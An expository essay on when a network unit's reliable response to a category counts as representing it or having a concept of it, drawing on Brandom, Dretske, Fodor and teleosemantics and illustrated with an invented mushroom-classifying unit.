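# When a reliable response to a category counts as representing a concept

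## Responding to a category, representing it, and having a concept of it

In the philosophy of mind, a representation is a state that is about something, as a belief can be about the weather, and a concept is a way of classifying things that can figure in thought. Many objects without beliefs or thoughts also sort the world into kinds, in that they behave one way in some circumstances and another way in the rest. Philosophers have worked for decades on what must be added to such sorting before it amounts to representing a kind, or to having a concept of it. The question has recently become a practical one too, because researchers who study artificial neural networks find parts of a network that respond to, say, pictures of dogs, and must decide whether to report that the network represents dogs or has the concept of a dog.

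In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, the philosopher Robert Brandom compares four cases. Iron rusts in some surroundings and not in others. A thermostat turns on a furnace when the room cools to 60 degrees. A trained parrot squawks "That's red" whenever a red thing is in view. A person looks at the same thing and reports that it is red. Brandom grants that all four classify in a thin sense, since each responds to some things and not to others.

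The parrot and the person share a reliable differential response, meaning one that a system regularly gives to things of one kind and withholds from others. Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars’ Two-Ply Account of Observation*, calls the underlying capacity a "reliable differential responsive disposition" and points out that, at least in simple cases, one can describe it in the language of physics, without mentioning minds. The parrot and the person might even make the same sounds in front of exactly the same objects, in which case no one could tell which was the parrot from a list of the objects and sounds.

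Brandom thinks nobody could know about the world through the senses without this capacity. A person who reacted identically to red things and green things could not see that anything was red. But the capacity falls far short of knowledge. Brandom (2008) observes in *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science* that iron also warms up or cools down, and shatters or holds together, depending on what happens to it, so differential response occurs throughout the inanimate world. If it were enough for thinking, everything would think, a conclusion he finds unacceptable. Someone sympathetic to panpsychism (the view that everything has a mind) might accept that conclusion, but would still have to explain the difference between the parrot and the person.

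Brandom, following Wilfrid Sellars, says the person differs from the parrot because the parrot can draw no conclusions from what it squawks. A more obvious answer is that the person is aware of the red thing and the parrot isn't, at least not in the same way. Brandom calls that answer easy and uninformative. "Aware" here means something close to "understands", and understanding is what we are trying to explain. Brandom's proposal is one of several, and it helps to split the problem before judging any of them.

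1. Does the state have content at all? Rust is a good sign of damp, but it may be that rust is not about damp, or about anything.
2. If the state has content, which category is its content? Every red thing the parrot met in training was also a coloured thing, and perhaps every one of them was a plastic toy.
3. Is that content conceptual? A state might be about red things and still give its owner no concept of red.

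Responding to a category, representing it, and having a concept of it are different, and one can occur without another. Even if the bend in a thermostat's metal strip represents a temperature, there is still a question of which temperature it represents. If someone holds a candle under the strip in a freezing room, the furnace stays off. The bend is inaccurate if it represents the temperature of the room, but accurate if it represents the temperature of the strip. People can therefore agree that the strip has content while disagreeing about what that content is, and neither answer requires the thermostat to have a concept of temperature.

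Taking the questions in this order slightly favors one side of a dispute that Brandom traces to the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The British empiricists assumed that ideas stand for things and tried to explain from there which inferences are good. On Brandom's reading, Spinoza and Leibniz held instead that an idea comes to stand for something through its role in reasoning, as a premise or a conclusion. Brandom sides with Spinoza and Leibniz. For anyone who agrees with him, whether a state has content and whether it is conceptual may be much the same question. For philosophers who explain content first and concepts afterwards, the two questions are separate.

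### Vehicle and content

A road sign that warns of a bend has a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the physical thing that does the representing, in this case painted metal. The content is what the vehicle represents, in this case that the road bends ahead. The two are easy to tell apart with road signs. If a work crew puts the sign beside a straight road, its content is false, even though the metal and paint are undamaged.

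People often confuse vehicles with contents when discussing neural networks, largely because of the word "feature". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers use it sometimes for a component inside a model and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The component is a vehicle, while the property is a content. Vehicles act on one another and eventually produce the network's output. The content is the condition outside the network that we must mention to explain why this activity suits the task.

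The distinction also separates two lines of research. Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, considers a network that distinguishes pictures of animals from pictures of inanimate objects. A researcher who asks which properties of the pictures the network detects, such as fur, scales or feathers, is studying content, while one who asks where in the network fur is detected is studying vehicles. The second researcher could find the exact location and still be wrong about whether it detects fur or only a furry texture. There may also be more than one kind of vehicle. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, distinguishes the contents stored in a network's weights, the connection strengths set by training, from the contents of the temporary activity that an input produces.

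"Representation" also has a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, a representation is a state with content, so it can be correct or incorrect. Williams and colleagues give a slightly more demanding definition, on which a representation is a component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. They add that people in machine learning often apply the word to any intermediate pattern of activity, whether or not it has a clear function of this sort. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a recent survey, makes the loose sense precise. It grades claims about features on a scale of six levels, of which "representation" is the lowest. At that level, a network represents a property if someone who looks at its internal activity can predict the property better than someone who does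 not, a standard by which a rusty nail also represents damp air.

Strict representation requires more than a reliable response, because a state with content can be in error. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* starts with two textbook kinds of case. Santa Claus is represented but does not exist, while the Earth exists but is falsely represented as flat. The third case, which is closer to network research, is a neural state that correlates tightly with pictures of the actress Halle Berry. The correlation does not establish that the state is about her. If it is, the state would be mistaken when it occurred in front of a lookalike. The nail, by contrast, makes no mistake if it rusts in dry air because somebody splashed it with acid.

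### What researchers find inside a network

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up and passes on a number based on the sum, called its activation. If a layer has 500 units, any input, such as a picture or sentence, produces a list of 500 activations there, which one can treat as a point in a 500-dimensional space. Researchers say a unit "fires" when its activation is high.

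Ideally, each unit in a language model would correspond to one category. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit whose activation is high whenever the text contains the word "blue" and near zero otherwise. If raising or lowering that activation also moved the model's output towards or away from blue things, researchers would conclude that the unit corresponds to the concept of blue. But many units respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things.

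One explanation is that networks store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. In a simple example from Shi and colleagues, a single number encodes two features. It is +1 when only the first is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. The encoding fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0, and this seldom matters if each feature is rare. In large networks, the same idea leads researchers to look for directions in activation space, each of which spans many units.

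So a feature, in the vehicle sense, need not be a unit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions and circuit components among the things called features. All are internal parts of the model that a researcher can intervene on. A broad working definition of a feature would be a unit, direction or other structure in a network's activations that researchers match with a human-readable property. Barez and colleagues also require that the feature's activation both predict the concept's presence and causally affect its presence or expression.

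Researchers find features in two main ways. The older way is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from a network's activations. For example, they label sentences as past or present tense, record the activations that the sentences produce in one layer, and train the probe to predict the labels from those activations. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contained information about tense. Researchers have to choose the property and supply the labels before they train the probe.

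A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It is a second, smaller network whose training consists in copying the activations of the first. An encoder turns the list of activations, *h*, into a much longer list, *z*, and a decoder tries to rebuild *h* from *z*. In the standard version, training minimises

‖*h* − D(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The left-hand term is the error in the copy. The right-hand term, the sum of the sizes of the entries in *z*, penalises the autoencoder for using many entries at once, so only a few are active for any one input. λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Each entry has its own direction in the original space, and researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a single recognisable property. A person or another program still has to name each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The name therefore comes from outside the network, as it does with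 a probe, although with a probe researchers choose the name before the search.

An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's internal state, made to see its effects downstream. Researchers can hold a unit at zero, or add a multiple of some direction to the activations, and compare the output with that of the unmodified network. This can show whether the network uses a piece of information, which a probe cannot show because it may detect information that the network never uses. However, an intervention may not reveal the whole representation. Barez and colleagues discuss a direction in language models that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request. They caution that finding this direction does not show that it is the only structure through which the model represents refusal, or that it captures all of it.

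The meaning of "concept" varies in this literature at least as much as that of "feature". Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, and humans need not have a word for it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of data points, so a network learns a concept to the extent that a set it picks out matches a set humans pick out. Unlike Brandom's definition, neither requires that anything follow from the fact that a concept applies to something.

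This is partly a dispute over a word. Brandom sees little point in arguing about the minimum that something must do to count as a concept. He accepts a low bar, perhaps one that lets in animals, infants or some computer programs, as long as its proponents don't then credit whatever meets it with everything that comes with concepts in the demanding sense. That condition seems right, and the practical risk is that people will ignore it. For example, a researcher might show that a network has a concept of poison, where "concept" means a set of data points, and a reader might conclude that the network understands what poison is.

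### Poisonous or red-capped?

In an invented example, a network sorts 1,000 photographs of mushrooms, 200 of poisonous species and 800 of edible ones. One of its units, U, fires on 190 of the poisonous mushrooms and 40 of the edible ones. Someone then notices that these 230 photographs are exactly the ones, out of the 1,000, in which the mushroom has a red cap.

| | Red cap: U fires | No red cap: U does not fire | Total |
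|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Edible | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

U responds differentially and reliably. If it represents anything, does it represent that the mushroom is poisonous or that it has a red cap?

In the loose sense, U represents both being poisonous and having a red cap, because all that sense requires is that looking at U helps predict the property. A probe that looked only at U and guessed "poisonous" whenever U fired would classify 950 of the 1,000 photographs correctly, compared with 800 for always guessing "edible". A probe that used U to detect red caps would classify all 1,000 correctly.

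In the strict sense, the two answers conflict because they differ on when U is in error. For the same counts in the table, U gave 40 false alarms and missed 10 poisonous mushrooms if it represents mushrooms as poisonous, but made no mistakes if it represents them as red-capped.

A perfect fit between a response and whatever triggers it does not by itself determine what the response is about. On the definition that Zhang and colleagues use, there is a good case that U represents red-capped, because it fires on exactly the photographs of red-capped mushrooms. But if those same 230 photographs were also the only ones taken on moss, U would fit that category equally well. Or suppose a forager can recognize poisonous mushrooms only by their red caps. Shown the photographs, he calls out "poisonous" at the same 230. We would say that he was wrong about 40 of them, which would be impossible if he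 meant "red-capped" just because his response fits that category perfectly.

But the forager has other beliefs about poison, and he would be sorry to learn that he had thrown away 40 good mushrooms. Those facts may be why it is right to say that he meant poisonous, and the example so far gives U nothing comparable. Holding U at zero would not settle what it represents either. We would expect the network to classify far fewer mushrooms as poisonous if U represented poison, but also if U represented red caps and the rest of the network treated them as a sign of poison.

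The table leaves out what the network's training rewarded, what the other units do when U fires, and how U would respond to a brown mushroom painted red. Theories of content differ on which of these facts matter, so they also differ on what, if anything, U represents.

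## Carrying information about a category

Tree rings are a sign of a tree's age and smoke is a sign of fire, even if nobody looks at them. One way to decide what U represents is to ask what its firing is a sign of in this sense. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarised a theory of this kind from his 1981 book. He wanted to explain minds in terms of information, so he needed a kind of information that exists whether or not a mind interprets it. Brandom regards this theory, and a rival one by Jerry Fodor, as refined versions of the old idea that to classify things is to respond to them differently.

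### Dretske's definition

Dretske defines what it takes for a signal *r* to carry the information that a thing *s* has a property F. If *k* stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities, two conditions must hold:

P(*s* is F | *r*, *k*) = 1

P(*s* is F | *k*) < 1

To carry the information that *s* is F, a signal must make it certain that *s* is F, and this must not have been certain already. The position of a fuel gauge's needle carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the tank is never empty when the needle is in that position.

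When U fires, the probability that the mushroom is poisonous is 190/230, or about 0.83. By this test, U does not carry the information that a mushroom is poisonous, even when it fires at one of the 190 that are. It does carry the information that the mushroom has a red cap, because the probability of a red cap rises from 0.23 to 1 when U fires.

The information a signal carries can depend on what the receiver already knows. Suppose a botanist who monitors U knows that the edible red-capped species don't grow in a certain wood. When U fires for a photograph from that wood, it is certain, given what she knows, that the mushroom is poisonous. The firing carries that information for her but not for someone who lacks her knowledge. Dretske thinks this is harmless because the same definition can also explain how she got that knowledge.

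Dretske rejects a probability threshold of 0.9 because a signal could then carry two pieces of information separately without carrying them together. For example, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that a mushroom is poisonous and 0.91 probable that it is rare, but only 0.83 probable that it is both. Dretske also holds that if C carries the information that B occurred, and B carries the information that A occurred, then C carries the information that A occurred. He calls this the xerox principle, because a perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing. A threshold of 0.9 would violate this principle, since each link in a chain could meet the threshold while the chain as a whole fell below it.

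A higher threshold would not help. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999999 chance of losing, yet no ticket holder knows before the draw that hers will lose. Dretske ties information closely to knowledge, so he concludes that no ticket holder has the information that hers will lose either.

The opposite worry is that hardly anything in the physical world has a probability of 1. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, considers the requirement a mistake, but not one that ruins the project. Dretske's defence is that every measurement takes some things for granted. The spring in a voltmeter could go soft, but we ignore that possibility when we ask whether the needle carries information about the voltage. He calls these background assumptions channel conditions and assigns their failure a probability of 0. U's perfect score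 on red caps depends on such conditions too, for instance that nobody has painted the mushrooms or lit them with a red lamp. Dretske concedes that the choice of which conditions to hold fixed is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic.

The probabilities also have to reflect a lawful dependence, not just a coincidence in the data. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the room next door, even if both happen to be at 72 degrees, because it would still read 72 if the room next door were colder. Similarly, if red caps and moss went together by accident in the 1,000 photographs, and U would still fire at a red cap on bare soil, then U carries information about red caps and none about moss. But this requirement can't separate two properties when a law connects them. All water contains oxygen, so whatever carries the information that a glass contains water also carries the information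 that it contains oxygen.

### Counting bits

An engineer would probably describe U with a different quantity, which comes from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. Shannon measured uncertainty in bits. If a property Z has several possible values with probabilities *p*, the uncertainty about it, called its entropy, is

H(Z) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A throw of a fair die has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The mutual information between Z and an internal state *h* is the uncertainty about Z that goes away, on average, once we know *h*:

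I(Z; *h*) = H(Z) − H(Z | *h*)

Before we look at U, the probability that a mushroom is poisonous is 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. If U fires, the probability becomes 190/230 and the entropy falls slightly, to 0.67 bits. If U does not fire, the probability is 10/770 and the entropy is 0.10 bits. U fires for 23% of the photographs, so the average remaining uncertainty about whether a mushroom is poisonous is 0.23 × 0.67 + 0.77 × 0.10, or about 0.23 bits, while no uncertainty remains about whether its cap is red.

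| | Poisonous | Red cap |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty before looking at U | 0.72 bits | 0.78 bits |
| Average uncertainty after looking at U | 0.23 bits | 0 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.49 bits | 0.78 bits |

U does not carry the information that a mushroom is poisonous by Dretske's definition, but it removes about two thirds of the uncertainty about poison by Shannon's measure. These results don't conflict, because Shannon's measure concerns the average amount of information and Dretske's definition concerns what information a particular signal carries. We can average the amounts of information in two messages, but, as Dretske remarks, there is no average of the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. Likewise, U has 0.78 bits of mutual information both with having a red cap and with not having one, even though its firing is evidence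 for the first and against the second.

A rule that U represents whichever category it has the most mutual information with would always favour a category on which U never makes a mistake, if there is one, because no category can have more mutual information with U than U's own entropy, 0.78 bits. A yes-or-no category reaches that figure only if it perfectly matches either U's firing or U's silence. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, accordingly treats information as only one of the conditions on representing a property. She also asks whether the system uses the information and whether its internal state could misrepresent the property.

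### The disjunction problem

Information in Dretske's sense cannot be false. If a mushroom is edible, nothing carries the information that it is poisonous. Because content can be false, the content of U cannot just be the information U carries on each occasion.

Perhaps a state's meaning depends on what generally causes it. In the simplest version of this idea, which Fodor called the crude causal theory, a mental symbol expresses whatever property reliably causes it to occur. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a problem case for this theory. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when she sees a fox in bad light. We want to say that the state means *dog* and that she has mistaken the fox for a dog. But foxes in bad light also reliably cause the state, so the crude theory implies that it means *dog or fox in bad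 light* and that she has made no mistake.

This is the disjunction problem, which Fodor brought to prominence in 1984. It arises for every repeatable mistake, because whatever reliably causes the state becomes part of its content. A freak event, such as a power surge, might still count as an error, but most of the errors we care about are repeatable.

The crude theory adds the 40 edible mushrooms that made U fire to U's content, so responding to them no longer counts as an error. The ten poisonous mushrooms that did not make U fire still count as misses. *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's theory, treats such misses as a second difficulty for the crude theory, since not every cat causes the symbol for cats. If we also drop those ten from the content, it covers 200 + 40 − 10 = 230 mushrooms, which are the red-capped ones, and U makes no errors.

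Counting only what happens in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view, may exclude the fox, but it does not exclude the 40 edible mushrooms, which make U fire in good light. It also does not settle what a state means in bad conditions. Fodor asked why a state that means *dog* in good light should still mean *dog* in bad light, when one could equally well say that it then means *dog or fox*.

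### The learning period

Dretske tried to account for error by looking at how a state acquires its role. He used the analogy of a map, where blue ink means water because mapmakers use it to carry the information that there is water at a certain place. If a careless mapmaker put blue ink where there is only grass, the ink would still mean water, so the map would be wrong.

Nobody assigns roles to brain states in this way, but Dretske thinks learning has the same effect. An adult shows a child birds and other things, and corrects her answers, until some structure in her head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. From then on, the structure means *bird*, so if she sees an airplane and says "bird", she has a false belief.

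Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which learning stops. Children use words only partly correctly for years, and it's hard to say when their mistakes stop being part of learning. This objection looks weaker for neural networks, since engineers know when they stopped adjusting the weights. But as Harding notes, many language models go through more than one training stage, with different objectives, so we would still have to decide which stage counts.

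A more serious objection, also Fodor's, concerns what would have happened if the training had gone differently. Suppose a learner sees no foxes during training, and a fox sets off her new state the day after training ends. A fox would have set it off the day before as well. So it seems that she learned to respond to dogs or foxes, and her response to the fox is not a mistake. Appealing to her teacher's intention to teach her *dog* would explain the content of her state by the content of the teacher's intentions, which we would then have to explain too.

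Dretske's own treatment of water and oxygen faces a similar problem. All the water a child learns from contains oxygen, so Dretske must explain why she doesn't learn the concept of something that contains oxygen. He answers that we can test her with rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. She won't call them water, because what she learned depends on the properties that make her respond.

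The test is sensible, and it keeps oxygen out of the concept of water, but it can also count U's apparent errors as correct responses. Suppose the training photographs had included only the 190 poisonous mushrooms with red caps and the 760 edible ones without. U's firing would have matched poison perfectly during training. If U later fires at an edible mushroom with a red cap, Dretske's test suggests that redness was what made it fire all along, so U represents red caps and has made no mistake. By the same reasoning, the child who calls an airplane a bird, which is Dretske's only example of an error, may have learned only a broader concept of winged things that fly, and so may not have made an error either.

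He could insist that the structure in the child's head developed in order to carry information about birds, whatever else sets it off. That may be right, but his reply would then depend mostly on what "in order to" means, and he would need an account of functions that does not rely on the teacher's intentions.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he published in 1987 and refined in 1990, does not mention learning. He noticed that mistakes depend on successes. Foxes make us think *dog* only because dogs do and foxes can look like dogs. If dogs stopped causing the thought, foxes would stop too, but if we learned to tell foxes apart, dogs would carry on causing it as before. The dependence runs in only one direction, so he called it asymmetric dependence. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents, a state X means *dog* if

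1. it is a law that dogs cause X;
2. anything other than a dog that causes X does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at each moment, and is not merely a matter of history.

The last condition excludes cases like that of Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had done so earlier, but salivation does not mean *food*. Together, the conditions rule out *dog or fox* as the meaning of X, because the law linking dogs-or-foxes to X depends on the law linking dogs to X.

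The theory implies that U represents red caps. If red caps stopped making U fire, so would poisonous mushrooms, since in this example U has no other way of detecting them. If all the poisonous species turned brown, they would stop making U fire, but edible mushrooms with red caps would still make it fire. U's link with poison therefore depends on its link with red caps, but not the other way round. Unlike the crude theory, this one seems to allow for misrepresentation. A brown mushroom with a red leaf stuck to it would make U fire, but only because red caps do, so the firing would be an error.

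The forager who calls out "poisonous" is a harder case. If he learned that red caps were harmless, he would stop calling out at them and look for another sign of poison. This may be the sort of dependence that Fodor needs, but it seems to hold because of what the forager means by "poisonous" and what he believes about red caps. Fodor can't appeal to either, since the dependence has to explain meaning. Several critics have asked why foxes would cause a particular chemical event in someone's brain only because dogs do, unless the event already meant *dog*. A defender could say that it doesn't matter what maintains the dependence, as long as we can describe it without mentioning meaning. That might save the definition but leave unclear how a physical state could come to satisfy it.

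Adams and Aizawa raised a different objection in 1994. A well-placed electrode could set off almost any brain state, and it would do so whether or not dogs could. Electrodes would therefore violate the second condition for every state they can set off. Interventions on neural networks raise the same problem, since a researcher can set U's activation to any value when there is no mushroom in the input. We could count only causes that reach U through the network's input. This seems reasonable, but we would need to justify it without assuming that U is about things outside the network.

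The theory also has trouble with things that nobody can tell apart. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that people once lumped together as jade. Neither could have stopped causing the thought of jade unless the other did too, so each causal link depended on the other. Under the three conditions, it seems the thought could not have meant *jadeite*, *nephrite* or even *jade*.

### Which link in the chain?

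Even a theory that solved the disjunction problem would have to specify which cause in the chain a state represents. Philosophers call this the distality problem. Light, a camera, an array of pixel values and several layers of units lie between a mushroom and U, and all of them help to make U fire. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* gives the example of a state that may be about a snake or about the snake-shaped impression it makes on the retina.

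Under Dretske's xerox principle, a signal can carry information about several links in a causal chain at once. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound carries both pieces of information. Dretske's definition of carrying information does not single out either one.

Using mutual information makes the problem worse. The pixel values fully determine U's activation, so their mutual information with U equals U's entropy, 0.78 bits. Red caps have just as much mutual information with U on the 1,000 photographs, but they would have less if a red leaf made U fire at a brown mushroom. By the data processing inequality, if A affects C only through B, then C cannot have more mutual information with A than with B. Choosing the cause with the most mutual information could therefore never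 favor the mushroom over the pixels.

Asymmetric dependence gives the same result. Suppose, for simplicity, that a single pattern of pixels makes U fire. If the pattern stopped making U fire, red caps would stop too. If red caps came to look different in photographs, they would stop making U fire, but the pattern would still do so. The argument that favoured red caps over poison therefore also favours the pattern over red caps, and firing at the red leaf is then not an error either. In reality many patterns make U fire, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an equally bad result in such cases. Breaking the link between one pattern and U would leave the other links intact, so the rest do not depend on any single link, and on Fodor's conditions U would have no meaning at all.

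Some theories explain errors better by using frequencies. Robert Rupert proposed in 1999 that a mental term for a natural kind, such as an animal species, refers to the kind whose members are most likely to set it off when its owner meets them. If one kind sets off a term in four of six encounters and another does so in three of three, the term refers to the second kind, and the four responses to the first were mistakes. But a dog can set off a term only through some sensory pattern, so the pattern will be at least as likely to set it off as the dog is. Rupert's best defence may be that sensory patterns are not natural kinds, but that defence relies on restricting what the term can refer to, not on frequencies.

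Roche (2019), in *Disjunction and distality*, tested 8 basic theories that rely only on causes and probabilities, and 240 hybrids of them. Some could handle the disjunction problem and others the distality problem, but none could handle both. This doesn't rule out every such theory, and Roche thinks one of three possible responses has some promise. Still, after 248 failures, it seems likely that a successful theory needs something besides causes and probabilities.

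Schulte suggested in 2018 that constancy mechanisms supply part of it. These mechanisms give the same result for the same object even when the light or angle changes, as when a white page still looks white at dusk. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* objects that Schulte's central condition is a narrower version of one Dretske offered in 1986, and that Schulte never argues for narrowing it. The proposal still has some appeal for U, because if U fires at red caps from every angle, no single pattern of pixels can be what it represents. But U could still represent the long disjunction of all the patterns that make it fire. Schulte therefore needs a further condition to exclude disjunctions, and the same paper calls that condition ad hoc.

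### Barns and barn facades

In *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, a chapter of *Articulating Reasons*, Brandom raises a problem about the probabilities themselves. He first concedes that a belief can sometimes be knowledge because it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer can offer no reasons for it. In his example, an expert can tell Toltec from Aztec pottery by looking, but she can't explain how and doesn't trust her judgment until she has run chemical tests. Her colleagues have noticed that her first impressions are usually right. Brandom thinks they can reasonably say, when she is right, that she knew before she ran the tests.

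How reliable a process is depends on the area in which we assess it. Brandom discusses Alvin Goldman's case of a driver who sees a real barn in good light and believes that it is a barn. The driver doesn't know that the county is full of barn facades, which look exactly like barns from the road. Many people hesitate to say that he knows he is looking at a barn, although his eyesight is fine and the barn is real. Brandom asks how large an area we should consider when we judge the driver's reliability.

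| Area | Real barns | Facades | Chance that an apparent barn is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's county | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| His state, where the other 99 counties have 1,000 real barns each and no facades | 99,010 | 990 | 99% |
| His country, where all the counties of the other 49 states resemble his own | 148,010 | 4,851,990 | 3% |

The driver is in his county, his state and his country at the same time. He judges barns reliably in the state but not in the county or the country, and nothing about him or the barn makes one of these the right area for measuring his reliability. Brandom concludes that the facts determine how reliable someone is only after we choose a reference class, the set of cases in which we count correct and incorrect judgments.

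Dretske faces much the same choice. He says you cannot see that Jimmy has come home if it might have been his twin, Johnny, no matter how rarely Johnny comes home at that hour. Whether it might have been Johnny depends on which possibilities we treat as relevant.

Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, replies that Brandom's argument does not undermine every account based on probabilities. He defends one on which a belief can be knowledge if it tracks the truth, with tracking defined in terms of conditional probabilities. He may be right about knowledge, but a shifting reference class is a bigger problem for a theory of content. U's firing makes poison certain in a wood where no red-capped mushrooms are edible, and impossible in a wood where they all are. It would be strange to say that U represents poison only in the first wood, when nothing in the network has changed. We could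 fix the reference class as the photographs that the network trained on, but then U's content would depend on its history, and not just on what its firing is a sign of now.

### What information secures

By the data processing inequality, however, no later unit can get more than 0.49 bits of information about poison from U, whatever it computes. A network that relied on U alone would misclassify at least 50 of the 1,000 mushrooms. To do better, it would need another source, such as a unit that responds to the shape of the stem. If a state had no mutual information with poison, we could reject any claim that the network uses that state alone to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones.

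A botanist who knows the counts can also use U as evidence. When she sees it fire, she can conclude that the mushroom has a red cap and is probably poisonous. Brandom similarly says that for the pottery expert's colleagues, taking her to be reliable means accepting the inference from her inclination to call a fragment Toltec to its being Toltec. The colleagues can make that inference even if the expert does not, and the botanist can make hers even if nothing in the network does. The botanist could similarly infer damp air from a rusty nail.

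A fuel gauge stuck at half full carries no information about the petrol in the tank. A driver who runs out of petrol can still fairly complain that the gauge was wrong, because its makers built it to show how much petrol there was, a purpose that no count of its readings would reveal.

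## Having the function of indicating a category

Parts of living things have functions, as fuel gauges do. A heart that has stopped is failing to perform its function, whereas a stone that pumps no blood is not failing, because it has no such function. Many philosophers hope to explain false content as a failure of this kind, in which a state does not do what evolution, learning or training put it there to do. This approach is called teleosemantics.

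Dretske adopted this approach in 1986. Feser (2010) explains it with a doorbell. When a fault makes the bell ring, we still say the ringing means that someone has pressed the button, because the bell's function is to indicate that. Dretske calls this functional meaning, to distinguish it from the natural meaning by which smoke means fire. The bell gets its function from us, however, so he still needed functions that nobody assigns.

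### Functions without a designer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* credits Larry Wright with the first developed version of the usual solution. In the 1970s he proposed that the function of X is Z if and only if

1. Z is a result of X's being there;
2. X is there because it does Z.

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because pumping kept their ancestors alive, while the thumping made no difference, so only pumping is the function. On Ruth Millikan's similar account, a proper function of an organ or instinct is, roughly, something its ancestors did that helps explain why they proliferated. A stopped heart can therefore still have the function of pumping. This is harder to explain if a part's function is just what it now contributes to the larger system, as Robert Cummins proposed in 1975, because a stopped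 heart contributes nothing.

Wright's formula counts some effects as functions when they are not. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go, he is holding the pole because doing so lets current run through him, but that is not the function of his grip. Similarly, in some common neural network designs, a unit that never fires receives no adjustments during training, so it stays silent because its silence prevents the changes that could make it fire. Most philosophers who accept a historical theory therefore require a process of selection, and Wright himself now requires that the effect be a benefit.

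Natural selection works on populations, whereas training usually adjusts a single network's weights repeatedly to reduce its errors. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats this as a form of artificial selection, in which a set of weights gets its function from its role in reducing error. This extension seems reasonable, since Dretske and others already allow that learning can create functions. The weights leading into U have their present values because changes towards those values made the network better at sorting mushrooms.

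### How an indicator gets a job

Dretske developed his account further in 1988. It starts from the relation he had earlier called "carrying information" and now called "indicating". Imagine a rat that gets food by pressing a bar, but only while a light is on.

1. A state C in the rat's brain occurs only when the light is on. C indicates the light but has no effect on the rat's pressing.
2. The rat sometimes presses the bar by chance, and gets food if the light is on.
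3. This conditioning builds a connection from C to pressing, because C occurs exactly when pressing brings food.
4. C now causes pressing, and does so because it indicated the light. Indicating the light has become its function, so C represents that the light is on.
5. If something else later sets off C in the dark, the rat presses the bar for nothing, and C has misrepresented the light as on.

The fourth step matters most because many states indicate things without having been recruited to control behaviour for that reason. Rust indicates water and oxygen, but that is not why it came to have any of its effects, so on this account it represents neither. Stich adds that Dretske counts a state like C, which represents something and helps shape behaviour, as a belief or at least a proto-belief.

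Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes two kinds of cause. A triggering cause comes just before its effect and regularly leads to it, as the light leads to the pressing. A structuring cause is whatever made the triggering cause have that effect, in this case the rat's training. What C indicated in the past therefore explains why C now causes pressing rather than grooming. Similarly, a photograph makes U fire, but the network's training explains why U's firing moves the output towards "poisonous".

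Dretske thought that representation requires the possibility of error. In *How to think about mental content*, Egan quotes his view that only a system able to get things wrong has "something approximating meaning" when it gets them right. But Dretske kept his earlier requirement that a state indicates a category only if the probability of the category, given the state, is 1. Selection can favour a state only for something it has actually done, so a state recruited for indicating dogs must never have occurred without a dog during its recruitment. Fodor doubted that recruitment often meets this standard.

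Suppose U's network was trained on photographs in the same proportions as the table of 1,000, with each mushroom labelled as poisonous or not. U then never indicated poison in the strict sense, so training could not have recruited it because it indicated poison. U did indicate red caps, so on the strict account it represents red caps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dretske sometimes hinted at a looser notion of indication, under which U might represent poison, but he never developed it.

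### The bacteria and the bar magnet

Some ocean bacteria cannot live in places with a lot of oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria can follow it upwards and die. Dretske was looking for an error that did not depend on human purposes, and the bacteria's movement upwards seemed to be one.

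However, it is an error only if the magnetosomes have the function of indicating where there is little oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked correctly and the bacteria were unlucky. The evolutionary history fits both descriptions, because the magnetosomes led earlier bacteria to safety by following the field.

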